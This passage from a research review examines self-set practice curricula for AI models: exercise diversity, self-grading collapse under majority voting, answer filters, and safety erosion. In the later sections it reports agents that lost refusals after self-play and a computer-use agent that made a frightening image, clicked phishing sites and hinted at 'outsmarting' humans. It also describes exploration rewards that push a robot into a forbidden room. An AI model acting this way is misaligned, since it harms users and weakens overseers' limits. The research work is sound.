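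This seems hard to reconcile with Sundaram and colleagues' success on problems that their model had failed 128 times in a row. Part of the explanation may be that some of those problems were already within the model's reach. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average would still fail 128 times in a row about 28% of the time. Feedback may matter more. Sundaram and colleagues' teacher learns whether its exercises help with the hard problems, and Bailey and colleagues' solver keeps attempting the theorems and learns from any proof it finds. Yoshiyama and colleagues' system gets no such feedback, so it can't distinguish useful exercises from ones that only look related. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the experiments also differ in subject, model and length of training.

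Yoshiyama and colleagues also measured how closely the wording of the exercises resembled the original problem. The similarity peaked early and then fell, while the solver's results stayed level. The proposer may have started writing exercises that looked different but were still useful preparation, or it may have begun to drift from the problem without yet harming the solver's results.

### Many questions, few kinds

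Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that model-generated practice tasks are useful only while they stay diverse, solvable and relevant. Diversity can be a problem even before training starts. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several language models to write 1,000 tasks each, without examples. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of thing a collection contains. DeepSeek-V4's tasks scored 12.0, GPT-5.5's scored 11.1, and those from Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. An existing collection of only 175 tasks scored 20.0.

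When Yu and colleagues used that whole collection as a source of examples, the score of the generated tasks rose to 29.1, and the tasks were closer to the collection in content. This suggests that a user's own examples could make practice more varied and more relevant. But Yu and colleagues warn that a self-play loop can amplify any bias in its starting examples, and that standard test scores may not reveal this for some time.

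Training can then narrow the range further. *R-Diverse* describes two ways exercises can seem more varied than they are. A system that checks for repetition only within each batch may return to the same few kinds of problem in later batches. Problems can also look different but need nearly the same reasoning. For example, a problem about two trains and one about two taps filling a bath can lead to the same equation.

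*R-Diverse* keeps a memory of earlier exercises and penalises repetition across the whole run. It also compares exercises by the skills they require instead of their wording. On ten benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, its gains lasted for more rounds than those of earlier self-play methods.

Mishra uses a map of mathematics instead. His system, Prism, sorts about 12,500 existing maths problems into 128 groups by meaning. It then gives the questioner a bonus for exercises that belong to neglected groups:

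reward = difficulty score × (1 + 5e^(−n/n̄))

Here n is a running count of recent exercises in the same group, and n̄ is the average count across all groups. The bonus multiplies the difficulty score by 6 for a group with no recent exercises, by about 2.8 for an average group, and by 1.25 for a group with three times the average. An impossible or trivial exercise has a difficulty score of zero, so its total score is zero however unusual it is.

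Prism scored highest on six of seven maths benchmarks in a comparison with five other self-play systems. It beat R-Zero by 3.98 points on problems from the AMC, an American school competition, and by 3.68 points on the Minerva Math benchmark. Some of this lead may have other causes. Prism starts each new questioner from the latest solver, whereas R-Zero continues with the old questioner. Prism also aims for exercises that the solver gets right 75% of the time.

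Other researchers have tried different ways to increase variety. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) masks part of the proposer's vocabulary. *OpenSIR* rewards exercises for being difficult, diverse and solvable. Without the reward for solvability, its model proposed harder but increasingly invalid problems and learned less.

Gains can fade for reasons other than lost variety. Yu and colleagues describe two maths models that trained repeatedly on problems paired with the models' own answers. By the third round, their average scores had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and from 45.3 to 50.6, but further rounds brought little improvement or lowered the scores. Yu and colleagues suspect that errors in the models' answers had accumulated, which more varied problems would not fix.

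Varied exercises can also be irrelevant to what the user wants. Prism's bonus pushes the questioner to cover all 128 groups about equally, which suits a user who wants a good all-round mathematician. For someone who needs only geometry, most of that practice would be on other topics, and only some of it would help with geometry. *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) gets new exercises by having the model write variants of the training problems it does badly on. This did consistently better than ordinary reinforcement learning, particularly on competition problems when the model had many attempts. As long as the training problems represent what the user wants, the variants stay close to it too.

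## What happens when the agent also judges its own success?

A relevant exercise can still do harm if its answer key is wrong. Suppose a user wants help with percentages, and a model sets itself this question: "A price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. What is the overall change?" The price ends up 4% lower, so if the model marks "no change" as correct, it will learn a mistake about the subject the user cares about. An irrelevant exercise with a wrong key would probably do less damage, because the user might never raise that subject.

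Bailey and colleagues' theorem prover avoided this problem because a compiler checked every proof. Most goals an agent might set itself have no such checker.

### Ways to check a self-set goal

Where possible, designers use a program to check the agent's success, as *Absolute Zero* does with Python. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) contrasts this with R-Zero, which relies on the model's own answers, and with SPICE, which bases its questions and answers on documents from a large collection. A program can still accept the wrong behavior if its test is flawed, as happened with the NetHack agents that hallucinated the oracle.

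Some goals, such as "the towel is folded", are hard to write as a rule, so designers can train a neural network to recognise success from camera images. This detector can fail on images unlike those it trained on. If a robot holds a block close to the camera, for example, the detector might wrongly classify the block as being on the shelf.

A language model can also write the code that checks whether a goal has been met. In OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 system, a language model writes code for simulated environments and their rewards. *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* describes a related design in which a language model writes each goal as a reward function and a separate agent practises the goals on which it is making progress. In preliminary experiments, a higher proportion of its goals were learnable than with an adaptation of OMNI-EPIC. But a learnable goal can still have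 a faulty check. If the goal is "put the cup on the table" and the code tests only the cup's height, an agent can make progress on the test by learning to hold the cup in the air.

Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, uses a language model to check whether the task is done. The model receives a text description of the agent's state, including its inventory, so it can easily confirm that the agent has made a pickaxe. Judging from such a description whether a house looks welcoming would be much harder.

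*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks signals of success from the strongest, formal proof checkers, to the weakest, a model's unaided opinion of its own work. It reports that systems with stronger signals have shown stronger self-improvement. This is not a controlled comparison, because the papers also differ in many other ways.

### Six wrong answers out of ten

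Many systems without an answer key, including R-Zero, count the model's most common answer as correct. This majority vote works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. If four of ten answers are right and the other six are all different, the right answer wins.

Voting fails when the model tends to make the same mistake. Suppose it answers the price question ten times, giving "no change" six times, the correct "4% lower" three times and "2% lower" once. GRPO, a common training method, makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group average and less likely if it is below. The table shows each answer's reward minus the group average.

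| Answer | Scored against the truth | Scored by majority vote | Scored by share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (6 answers) | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.14 |
| 4% lower (3 answers) | +0.7 | −0.6 | −0.16 |
| 2% lower (1 answer) | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.36 |

Under the majority vote, training reinforces the six wrong answers and suppresses the three right ones, so the mistake becomes more common in the next round. Once all ten answers are "no change", they all earn the full reward, and training has no difference in reward to learn from. A teacher that selects uncertain questions will then treat this one as mastered and stop selecting it.

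Questions on which a model's most common answer is wrong are easy to find. Yoshiyama and colleagues sampled 512 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of their 28 programming problems and grouped programs that behaved alike. The right solution formed the largest group on only ten of the problems. On one of the others, 30% of the model's answers were right, but a wrong solution was still more common.

### Seven runs, with and without a filter

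*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separately studies two parts of a self-play system: the filter, or "gate", that decides which exercises enter the training pool, and the reward for working on exercises already in the pool. According to the paper, most attempts to stabilise self-play have concentrated on the reward.

A single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote and solved two kinds of exercises. In the coding task, the solver predicts what a Python function will print for a given input. The other task uses a small invented language with fifteen operators and two whole-number variables. For instance, if x is 1 and y is 4, MAX(ADD(x, 3), MUL(y, 2)) equals 8. The invented language avoids some complications of Python because every valid expression has exactly one whole-number answer and the language was new to the model.

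In the coding task, the filter, like *Absolute Zero*'s, rejected programs that crashed or gave different results on a second run. With the filter off, the software accepted anything it could parse.

Pu and colleagues rewarded the solver either for matching the true output or according to the share of its 16 answers that agreed. The proposer earned more when the solver failed. They judged failure against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

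| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Coding accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
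| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Model before training | | | About 0.14 | About 0.53 |

With the filter on, a model that graded all its own work reached 0.67 in coding, close to the 0.71 it reached with true answers. Python affected the self-graded training only by rejecting programs that crashed or gave inconsistent output.

With the filter off, coding accuracy fell almost to zero under every combination of rewards. Performance also fell on two other tests, in which the model had to work out a program's input or write new code. In the small language, however, only the self-graded solvers fell well below their starting point, while solvers rewarded for true answers stayed close to it. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is enough without the filter, but their results support this only for coding. They explain the difference by saying that the small language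 already rules out the ambiguous answers that the filter is meant to catch.

### Two routes to collapse

The unfiltered coding runs failed in different ways, depending on how the solver earned its reward. When the reward was based on true outputs, the runs failed because some programs don't have a single true output. A Python program that prints a set of words, for example, can print them in a different order each time it runs, and even a perfect solver can't predict the order. The proposer's reward rises when the solver fails, so it gains from writing such programs. These programs filled the pool, and the solver's reward stopped conveying useful information. This better explains why the solver stopped improving than why it lost the skill it started with.

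Pu and colleagues rewarded the solver for agreement among its answers and tracked the gap between that reward and its true accuracy. With the filter on and both roles self-graded, the gap stayed near zero. Without the filter, it rose to about 1 within roughly 200 steps, which means the solver had learned to give the same answer in nearly all 16 attempts at an exercise, and nearly all were wrong.

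Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on a false consensus, bad exercises earned higher rewards than good ones, because agreement was easiest to reach when the exercise was ambiguous. The filter probably helps by leaving exercises with one definite answer, where answers that agree are more often right.

### Why a better-informed proposer made things worse

Pu and colleagues also found that a self-graded solver collapsed in fewer steps when its proposer had access to true answers, which they call the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". Rewarding the proposer based on these answers led it to write clean, well-structured programs, and the solver's answers converged fastest on these. The true answers affected only the choice of exercises. The solver was still rewarded for agreement among its own answers, whether or not they were correct.

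The evidence for this effect is weak. Both coding runs ended near zero, so they differed only in how quickly they got there. In the small language, the run whose proposer used true outputs ended higher, at 0.38 versus 0.18. The explanation also fits poorly with the finding that agreement is easiest on ambiguous exercises. The coding runs do show that giving the proposer true answers doesn't protect a solver that never gets them.

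### How small a leak does harm?

To find out how strict the filter must be, Pu and colleagues let through a fixed share of the programs it would have rejected, in a setup where both roles graded themselves. When 5% leaked through, the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training exercises rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but coding accuracy on separate test questions hardly changed (0.674 to 0.668). Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

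The collapse did not show up in a broader score that averaged several kinds of test. At a 40% leak, that score was 0.329, slightly above its value before training, so a user who watched only the average would not have noticed the model losing the skill it was practising.

In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run whose filter stayed strict. This is odd because the same leak had barely lowered accuracy when it was present from the start. Some of the difference may be chance variation between runs.

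A strict filter can also leave the solver short of new exercises. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's exercises entered the pool, and learning stalled once the solver had exhausted the old ones. Loosening the filter did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest adding exercises from outside instead.

### Labels that lose accuracy

A filter for broken programs doesn't help with a valid question like the one about prices. The result then depends on the label, the answer that the system treats as correct. *R-Zero* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on maths tests after three rounds of training on labels from its own majority votes. The gain alone doesn't show how many of the labels were right.

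Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AERO*, measured this over five rounds with another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, comparing majority voting with their own cross-check. The cross-check takes the two most common answers to a question and asks the model to solve it twice more, each time assuming that a different one of those answers is wrong. If both new attempts reach the same result, that result becomes the label. Otherwise the system discards the question.

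| Round | Majority-vote labels correct | Cross-checked labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 72.3% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| 4 | 43.3% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 50.9% |

On the price question, the cross-check would yield the right label only if the model returned to "4% lower" even after being told to assume that this answer was wrong. Half of the labels that passed this demanding test in the last round were wrong. The self-written questions had no answer key, so Gao and colleagues checked the labels against answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Some of those answers may also be wrong, particularly on the hardest questions.

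The model's average over nine benchmarks still rose, from 45.7 to 48.5 with the cross-check and to 46.9 with majority voting. These figures come from the best of five rounds for each version, and the labels may have been fairly accurate in that round. Gao and colleagues attribute the falling label accuracy to harder questions. Their system trains only on questions where the model's answers moderately disagree, and a vote is least reliable when the answers disagree. A teacher that favors uncertain questions therefore tends to make labels chosen by vote less accurate.

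*Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes several repairs. One method, Self-Harmony, asks each question in two wordings and scores every answer by the harmonic mean of its two frequencies:

score = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a and b are the shares of responses that give a particular answer under each of the two wordings. A wrong answer given 60% of the time under one wording and 10% under the other scores 0.17, while a right answer given 30% and 40% of the time scores 0.34 and is chosen. This helps when the wording causes the mistake, but not when the model gets percentages wrong however the question is worded.

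The paper's system, DiagEvo, filters questions partly by the ratio of votes between the two leading answers. A strict enough threshold would remove the price question, where the vote was six to three, but it would keep a question where nine out of ten answers shared a mistake. In an earlier system, SRT, majority-vote training improved performance at first, but performance collapsed in longer runs. Filtering by consistency delayed the collapse.

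An agent's own labels can become more reliable during training. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge on pairs of responses, labelling one of each pair as better without any outside check. It later compares these labels with Claude Opus 4.8's preferences. Claude agreed more than 60% of the time in every round when the label favoured the solver's usual response. It agreed only 21.1% of the time in the first round when the label favoured a response that broke the problem into parts, so most of those labels picked the worse response. They became more reliable as the solver improved, which shows that a labelling rule can be wrong for a weak solver but useful for a stronger one.

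### Collapse with a sound grader

Self-training can collapse even when the model doesn't grade itself, so a collapse alone doesn't prove that self-grading caused it. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained language models on a fixed set of programming tasks with an outside program as the grader. In one run, Qwen-2.5-7B's first-attempt success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, although the tasks and grader had not changed. In Lin's interpretation, continued training narrowed the model to a few brittle patterns and overwrote its general ability to write code.

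That run used a single random seed, but Lin saw the same rise and fall in repeated runs of ten 20-step stages, with models of two sizes. Penalties that kept the model close to its earlier state didn't prevent the fall. Stopping each stage soon after the expected peak and continuing from the best saved version raised the 7B model's average final score from 11.8% to 22.2%, though from only three runs. Switching to GRPO instead raised the score to 20.7%, but the model still lost about 17 points between its peak and the end of each stage.

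Pu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about self-grading because their filtered runs, which used the same model and training method, kept improving. Still, a user who sees a self-trained model get worse should check for overtraining as well as wrong labels.

### What protected the runs that succeeded

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that the model's self-assigned labels became steadily more accurate over three rounds, even as the selected questions got harder. These questions came from an unlabelled collection, not from a questioner rewarded for finding new ways to split the solver's answers, which may explain why the results differ from Gao and colleagues'.

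Yoshiyama and colleagues' test-time self-play looks like the clearest counterexample, because it trains a model for a problem whose solution nothing can check. But the exercises themselves have a strict verifier. The order in which the model writes them matters:

1. The proposer drafts an exercise and writes a Python program to solve it.
2. It then rewrites the exercise to fit what the program actually does, and adds test inputs.
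3. Python runs the program on those inputs to produce the right outputs.
4. A filter rejects exercises whose programs crash, run too long or give the same output for every input, and the proposer pays a penalty for each one.

If the proposer writes a faulty program, the second step rewords the exercise slightly so that the program solves it correctly. The answer key is then still right, as long as the new wording describes the program accurately. The solver is rewarded for matching the program's outputs, not for agreeing with itself. This combination of a filter on the exercises and a reward based on true outputs worked best in Pu and colleagues' coding task.

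The runs also lasted only 50 steps. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, it took about 200 steps for the solvers' self-grading to stop tracking correctness, although steps in different systems aren't directly comparable. Yoshiyama and colleagues checked that the solver's answers stayed varied during training, but warn that the proposer could still learn to exploit its reward with exercises that don't help with the original problem.

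They suggest trying the method with simulators and database engines, which can also be run to produce a right answer. A model that practises writing condolence letters has no such program to run.

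## Does self-directed practice weaken limits the user expects?

A self-set curriculum can produce a system that does things the user never wanted, even when the exercises are relevant and the verifier is reliable. The practice itself can do damage. For example, a robot might break objects while learning to handle them. Training can also change behaviour outside the exercises, and a language model that used to refuse harmful requests may start to carry them out.

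### The bag, the glass and the forbidden room

Baldassarre and colleagues warn that an agent exploring on its own might search a bag, break objects or enter a forbidden room. They did not observe these behaviors in an experiment, but exploration rewards make all three likely.

Suppose a robot earns a count bonus of 1/√N for its Nth visit to a room and has entered each permitted room 99 times. Its next visit to one of them earns 0.1, while a first visit to the forbidden room would earn 1. The longer the robot obeys, the stronger its relative incentive to enter the forbidden room, because the bonus for permitted rooms keeps shrinking while the forbidden room's stays at 1. The robot has a similar incentive to open a closed bag, which holds many unfamiliar objects.

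Glasses are a problem for teachers that favour intermediate difficulty, because the score p(1 − p) is highest for objects the robot drops half the time, whether they are plastic cups or wine glasses. A prediction-error reward may add to the damage, because the robot can't predict where the pieces will land.

A designer can cancel the bonus for the forbidden room with a penalty, but only after learning that the room is off limits. Some limits, such as not hurting people, hold in every home. Others depend on the household or the moment, such as Baldassarre and colleagues' example of not interrupting people who are talking.

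Practising in simulation avoids breakages. Most language models practise in a similarly protected setting, where a bad answer to a coding exercise harms nobody. But this practice still changes the model that the user later gets.

### Refusals before and after self-play

Developers train language models to refuse requests for things like malicious software. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model keeps such limits when it trains itself. They took four models trained with *Absolute Zero*'s self-play on coding exercises and compared each with its starting model.

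Three of their tests, HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench, consist of harmful requests, and the score is the share of responses that a judging model rates as safe. RedCode-Gen consists of 160 requests for malicious software, and the score is the share refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% to 59.5% | 59.0% to 56.3% | 75.4% to 69.2% | Not tested |
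| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8% to 57.0% | 70.3% to 58.7% | 78.2% to 70.8% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 70.5% to 63.5% | 70.0% to 59.3% | 82.1% to 72.7% | 31.3% to 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 66.5% to 60.8% | 55.3% to 45.0% | 73.4% to 67.7% | 32.5% to 5.0% |

Every safety score fell after self-play. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 malware requests before self-play and only one afterwards. Over the same training, its score on a set of maths problems rose from 54.0% to 72.6%, so a user who tested only its maths would have seen only an improvement. When Shao and colleagues ran the self-play themselves for 200 steps and tested two models every ten steps, safety gradually declined.

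Some of the decline may reflect greater skill. HEx-PHI counts a response as unsafe only if it gets the worst of five scores, which means it fully carries out the harmful request. A clumsy attempt therefore counts as safe, so a model that gets better at following instructions can fail more often without becoming more willing to do harm. RedCode-Gen is better evidence of a change in willingness because it counts only clear refusals.

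### A computer-use agent that stopped refusing

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates desktop software by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. A curriculum generator gives it exploration tasks that get harder as it improves. They tested its safety on 140 of the 492 cases in RiOSWorld, which contains risky requests from users and risky surroundings, such as phishing websites. They recorded how often the agent completed the unsafe act.

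| Risk category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Web | 54.5% | 68.2% |
| Multimedia | 60.0% | 91.7% |
| Office software | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Code | 68.2% | 77.3% |
| Social media | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Phishing email | 55.6% | 72.7% |
| reCAPTCHA | 44.4% | 12.5% |
| Accounts | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| Phishing websites | 18.2% | 71.4% |
| All cases | 39.5% | 55.3% |

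The overall rise is clearer than the changes in single categories because each category has only 14 cases on average. The figures for phishing websites fit two unsafe cases out of 11 before training and either five out of seven or ten out of 14 afterwards, so the two runs don't seem to have counted the same cases.

Skill is again part of the explanation, because an agent that can't do basic things like save a file can't finish a harmful task either. SEAgent's success rates on ordinary tasks in five programs rose from 4–23% to 23–42%. But a separate measure of unsafe intent, as judged by GPT-4o, also rose in most categories.

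In one case, a user asked SEAgent to insert a horrific picture into a normal video, with a caption meant to frighten people on social media. The agent refused before training, but afterwards it opened an image editor, typed the caption and saved the file. It also began clicking on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

### Was the curriculum to blame?

These before-and-after comparisons don't show whether the self-set tasks caused the damage, because any further training might have done the same. *Absolute Zero* reports that a Llama model's reasoning during self-play mentioned outsmarting less intelligent humans, but this anecdote doesn't show the cause either. To learn anything from it, we would need to know how often similar reasoning appeared in both self-play and other kinds of training.

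Shao and colleagues looked for what had made the smaller coding model less safe. Its self-written exercises were harmless coding tasks, so it had not learned from bad examples. They then collected the correct solutions from self-play and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them. The share of safe responses was 70.5% at the start, 63.5% after self-play and 52.25% after imitation. They suspect that the pressure to get better at tasks reduces safety, whatever the tasks contain. But both trained versions used self-written exercises, so the comparison tests the effect of the training method, not the effect of who set the tasks.

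Another of their experiments suggests that the damage can occur without self-set tasks. A coding agent worked on 50 problems from an existing benchmark and wrote notes on what had succeeded. With those notes available, it refused 54.4% of the malware requests, down from 99.4% without them. Its weights had not changed, and it had not chosen the problems. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect and attributes it to the form of such records, which list actions to carry out. For example, a record of how to light a stove is harmless in itself but may make an agent more likely to light one when it shouldn't.

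Training on externally supplied examples can also do harm. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the loss of safety that can follow training on reasoning examples, using 10,000 examples with no harmful content.

Yet some training on human-set tasks seems to leave safety intact. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, examined models that had learned maths or coding by reinforcement learning with checkable answers. On five sets of harmful prompts, they report that safety held steady or improved. The training maximises

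share of correct answers − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL measures how far the new model's responses have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each way of responding by w = e^(g/β), where g is its chance of success, and then rescales the results to add up to one. If s is the chance that a way of responding is safe, safety changes by at most

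|Cov(s, w)| / E(w)

Cov is the covariance, which is zero if successful ways of responding are no more or less safe than the others. When the user asks for a bomb recipe, a maths reward is zero for every response, so all the weights are equal and the formula predicts no change.

However, the formula treats each prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on maths can therefore change the response to the bomb request, an effect the formula leaves out. The *Absolute Zero* models also trained on checkable answers, through self-play with Python, but still became less safe. The self-set tasks might explain why this result differs from Cho and colleagues' results, but so might the starting models, the training settings or the tests.

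*SEABench* (2026) compares agents that improve themselves with agents that don't. The first group had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts and the second had 833. Because the second group had no alternative training, we can't tell whether the additional failures came from self-improvement in particular or from further training of any kind.

A proper control would train two copies of a model by the same method for the same number of steps, one on exercises it writes and the other on exercises people write, and then compare their refusals. Jana and colleagues came close when they compared self-play with training on real programming problems, but they measured skill rather than refusals. Until someone measures refusals this way, the safest reading is that further training without safety content can erode limits, and that self-set tasks may or may not worsen the erosion.

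A self-set curriculum makes it harder to prevent practice from weakening the limits the user expects. Shao and colleagues point out that developers can add safety examples to a training set they manage themselves, but have less control over data that a system generates as it trains.

### The price of protecting refusals

One remedy is to repeat some safety training afterwards. When Shao and colleagues did this with 1,000 pairs of responses, the smaller general model's HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

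*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) instead protected refusals during training. It applied *Absolute Zero*'s method and another self-training method to three small safety-trained models. Without protection, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps. This is a larger drop than on Shao and colleagues' general tests, perhaps because these models had more safety training to lose.

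The protection works in three steps:

1. A tool called a transcoder breaks down the model's internal activity into many separate features.
2. The researchers pick out the features that do most to make a refusal likely, between 1.2% and 1.8% of the total.
3. During self-training, the model pays a penalty when the activity of those features moves away from its original pattern.

The objective becomes the usual self-training reward minus λ times the size of that movement. To check that they had found the right features, Liu and colleagues switched them off in a Llama model, and its refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 48.7%. Changing an equal number of random features had no consistent effect.

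With the penalty, refusals stayed above 95%. The cost in skill was small in two longer or larger tests:

| Model and length of training | Safety score, without and with penalty | Skill score, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 500 steps | 69.85%, 98.47% | 64.72%, 64.58% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 5,000 steps | 61.24%, 95.81% | 45.82%, 45.37% |

The more common approach of adding a separate reward for safe responses prevented only part of the decline and reduced the gains in skill.

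A stronger penalty also makes the model refuse harmless requests, which the skill scores don't include. Liu and colleagues say only that the rate of these refusals stayed below 18% at the chosen strength. If it was close to that limit, the model refused about one harmless request in six, which many users would find intolerable.

The exact figures need confirmation because the paper gives λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and reports the same safety score of 69.85% for two different models. The protected features relate only to refusing harmful requests, so they would not stop a household robot from opening a bag.

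A model can also generate its own safety examples. *ThinkSafe* (2026) prompts a model to refuse harmful requests, filters its responses with a separate safety classifier and trains the model on those that pass. Safety improved substantially while reasoning stayed competitive. The paper uses a fixed set of examples and leaves repeated self-training for future work, so it isn't clear how well the method would work inside a self-set curriculum.

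### Should safety come first?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety must precede the deployment of open-ended AI agents. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, based on what is novel and learnable to an observer. In their notation, the risk that an observer at time t assigns to a future product A is

R(A) = E[h(A) | M]

where h(A) is the harm A would do and M is everything the observer has learned by time t. A safety check approves products whose risk is below some threshold. But because the system keeps producing things that are harder to predict, the products the observer has checked may say little about later ones. A family that approves everything its robot can do this week has not approved what it will learn next month.

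Sheth and colleagues add that a mistake in an open-ended system is hard to trace, because nobody can easily recreate the conditions that led to it. They also see an unavoidable trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in addition to the tension between creativity and control that Ecoffet and colleagues described.

Sheth and colleagues show why an old safety check may stop being valid, but not that harm will follow. A program that composes ever stranger melodies could surprise its listeners for years without hurting anyone. They accept a version of this point, noting that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a failure of alignment.

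Sheth and colleagues also answer the objection that groups of open-ended agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves. They reply that cooperation in controlled settings may not last in longer and freer ones. Another objection is that open-ended search can improve safety by finding situations in which a system fails, and the experiments with mice and cheese support this. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit, but say the same search can produce failures that are harder to predict.

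A third objection is that limits on open-ended systems may not work, or may hold back valuable science. They answer that they don't want to restrict development broadly, only to have the risks analysed early. This is weaker than their stated position, which calls for addressing the risks "before further development". A laboratory that wanted to follow their advice would not know whether it could continue training before the safety research was finished.

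Their argument is also a problem for the demand that safety come first. If approval expires as a system learns, no amount of testing before deployment can be enough for a system that keeps learning afterwards. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an alternative, "safe-by-coevolution", in which safety must develop alongside capability. Sheth and colleagues' practical proposals are similar, because they include continuous testing and oversight that adapts as the system changes.

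To put this into practice, Shao and colleagues suggest that developers run safety tests on every change an agent makes to itself before the change goes live, and keep an earlier version, known to be safe, that they can restore. Such a test would easily have caught the coding model whose refusals fell from 50 to one. These measures would help less with a robot that learns in someone's home, because restoring its earlier software doesn't repair the glasses it broke while practising.

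## How can the user's goals be built into the curriculum?

Safety tests and backups deal with unwanted practice only after it has happened. Users can also influence practice in advance by supplying sample tasks, a probability distribution over tasks, a description in words, or feedback on what the agent has found so far. An agent that practises only the user's tasks may never succeed at them, so the curriculum still has to choose intermediate tasks, partly by using a measure such as difficulty or current reward.

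### Sample tasks

An agent that seeks out hard or surprising tasks can easily get distracted. Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions*, give the example of training a self-driving car to do flips, which would be novel and challenging but not particularly beneficial. Their method trains three neural networks together. A setter proposes goals, a solver attempts them, and a judge predicts how likely the solver is to succeed. Training gives the setter three aims:

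- Validity: propose goals like those the solver has reached before, even by accident while it was attempting something else.
- Feasibility: match a requested success rate, f, which the software draws at random between 0 and 1.
- Coverage: propose varied goals.

The penalty for missing the requested success rate is

(J(g) − log(f/(1 − f)))²

where J(g) is the judge's prediction for goal g, expressed as log odds. If the software requests a success rate of 0.5 and the judge gives the goal a 90% chance, the penalty is about (2.2 − 0)² = 4.8. A goal with an even chance has no penalty.

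None of these aims depends on what the user wants. If the user can supply sample tasks, a fourth network learns to distinguish them from the setter's goals, and the setter is penalized for goals that don't resemble the samples. Racanière and colleagues chose a type of network that can show how to move the setter's goals toward the user's even when the two don't overlap at all. This matters early in training, when the goals the agent can reach may look nothing like what the user wants. The other three aims remain necessary because resemblance alone would lead the setter to propose tasks that are still too hard for the agent.

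They tested this in two environments. In the first, an agent in a simulated room has to bring a given colour, or two given colours side by side, to the centre of its view. To see green in a room without green objects, for example, it might carry a yellow object to a blue one and look at the place where they meet. The user's tasks were pairs drawn from 12 bright colours. Agents that practised only these pairs learned nothing, because random behaviour rarely produces such a pair. The setter eventually taught the pairs without sample tasks, but it taught them much sooner with sample tasks, without worsening the agents' results on random colour tasks.

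The second environment is a grid of two-coloured objects that merge when the agent picks up one after another. The agent can't put anything down, so a wrong choice is permanent. The user's tasks were the hardest available and required merging half the objects in the room. Agents that practised only these tasks began learning earlier than the setter's solver. The tasks were always possible and easy enough for a beginner to complete occasionally, whereas the setter had to learn which goals were possible in each room because the colours changed every episode. Once it had learned this, its solver overtook the other agents and mastered the tasks sooner.

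Each result comes from only three runs, but the contrast suggests an easy check for anyone who has sample tasks. If an untrained agent ever completes one, direct practice may be the better way to start.

A more recent method also predicts success but doesn't use the user's samples. Salt and Gallagher (2025), in *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to predict which states the agent is likely to reach, then discard candidate goals that look too easy or too hard. One optional rule for choosing among the rest adds up p(1 − p), which favors intermediate difficulty, the recent change in p, which measures learning progress, and the distance from familiar goals, which measures novelty. In a test where the agent had to hold a motor at a requested speed, the method reached about 90% of the goals in all three of its best runs. Random goals also led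 to 90% in some of their three best runs, but not all. This advantage is small, but sample tasks could have added little in this test because the motor's user might ask for any speed.

### A target distribution

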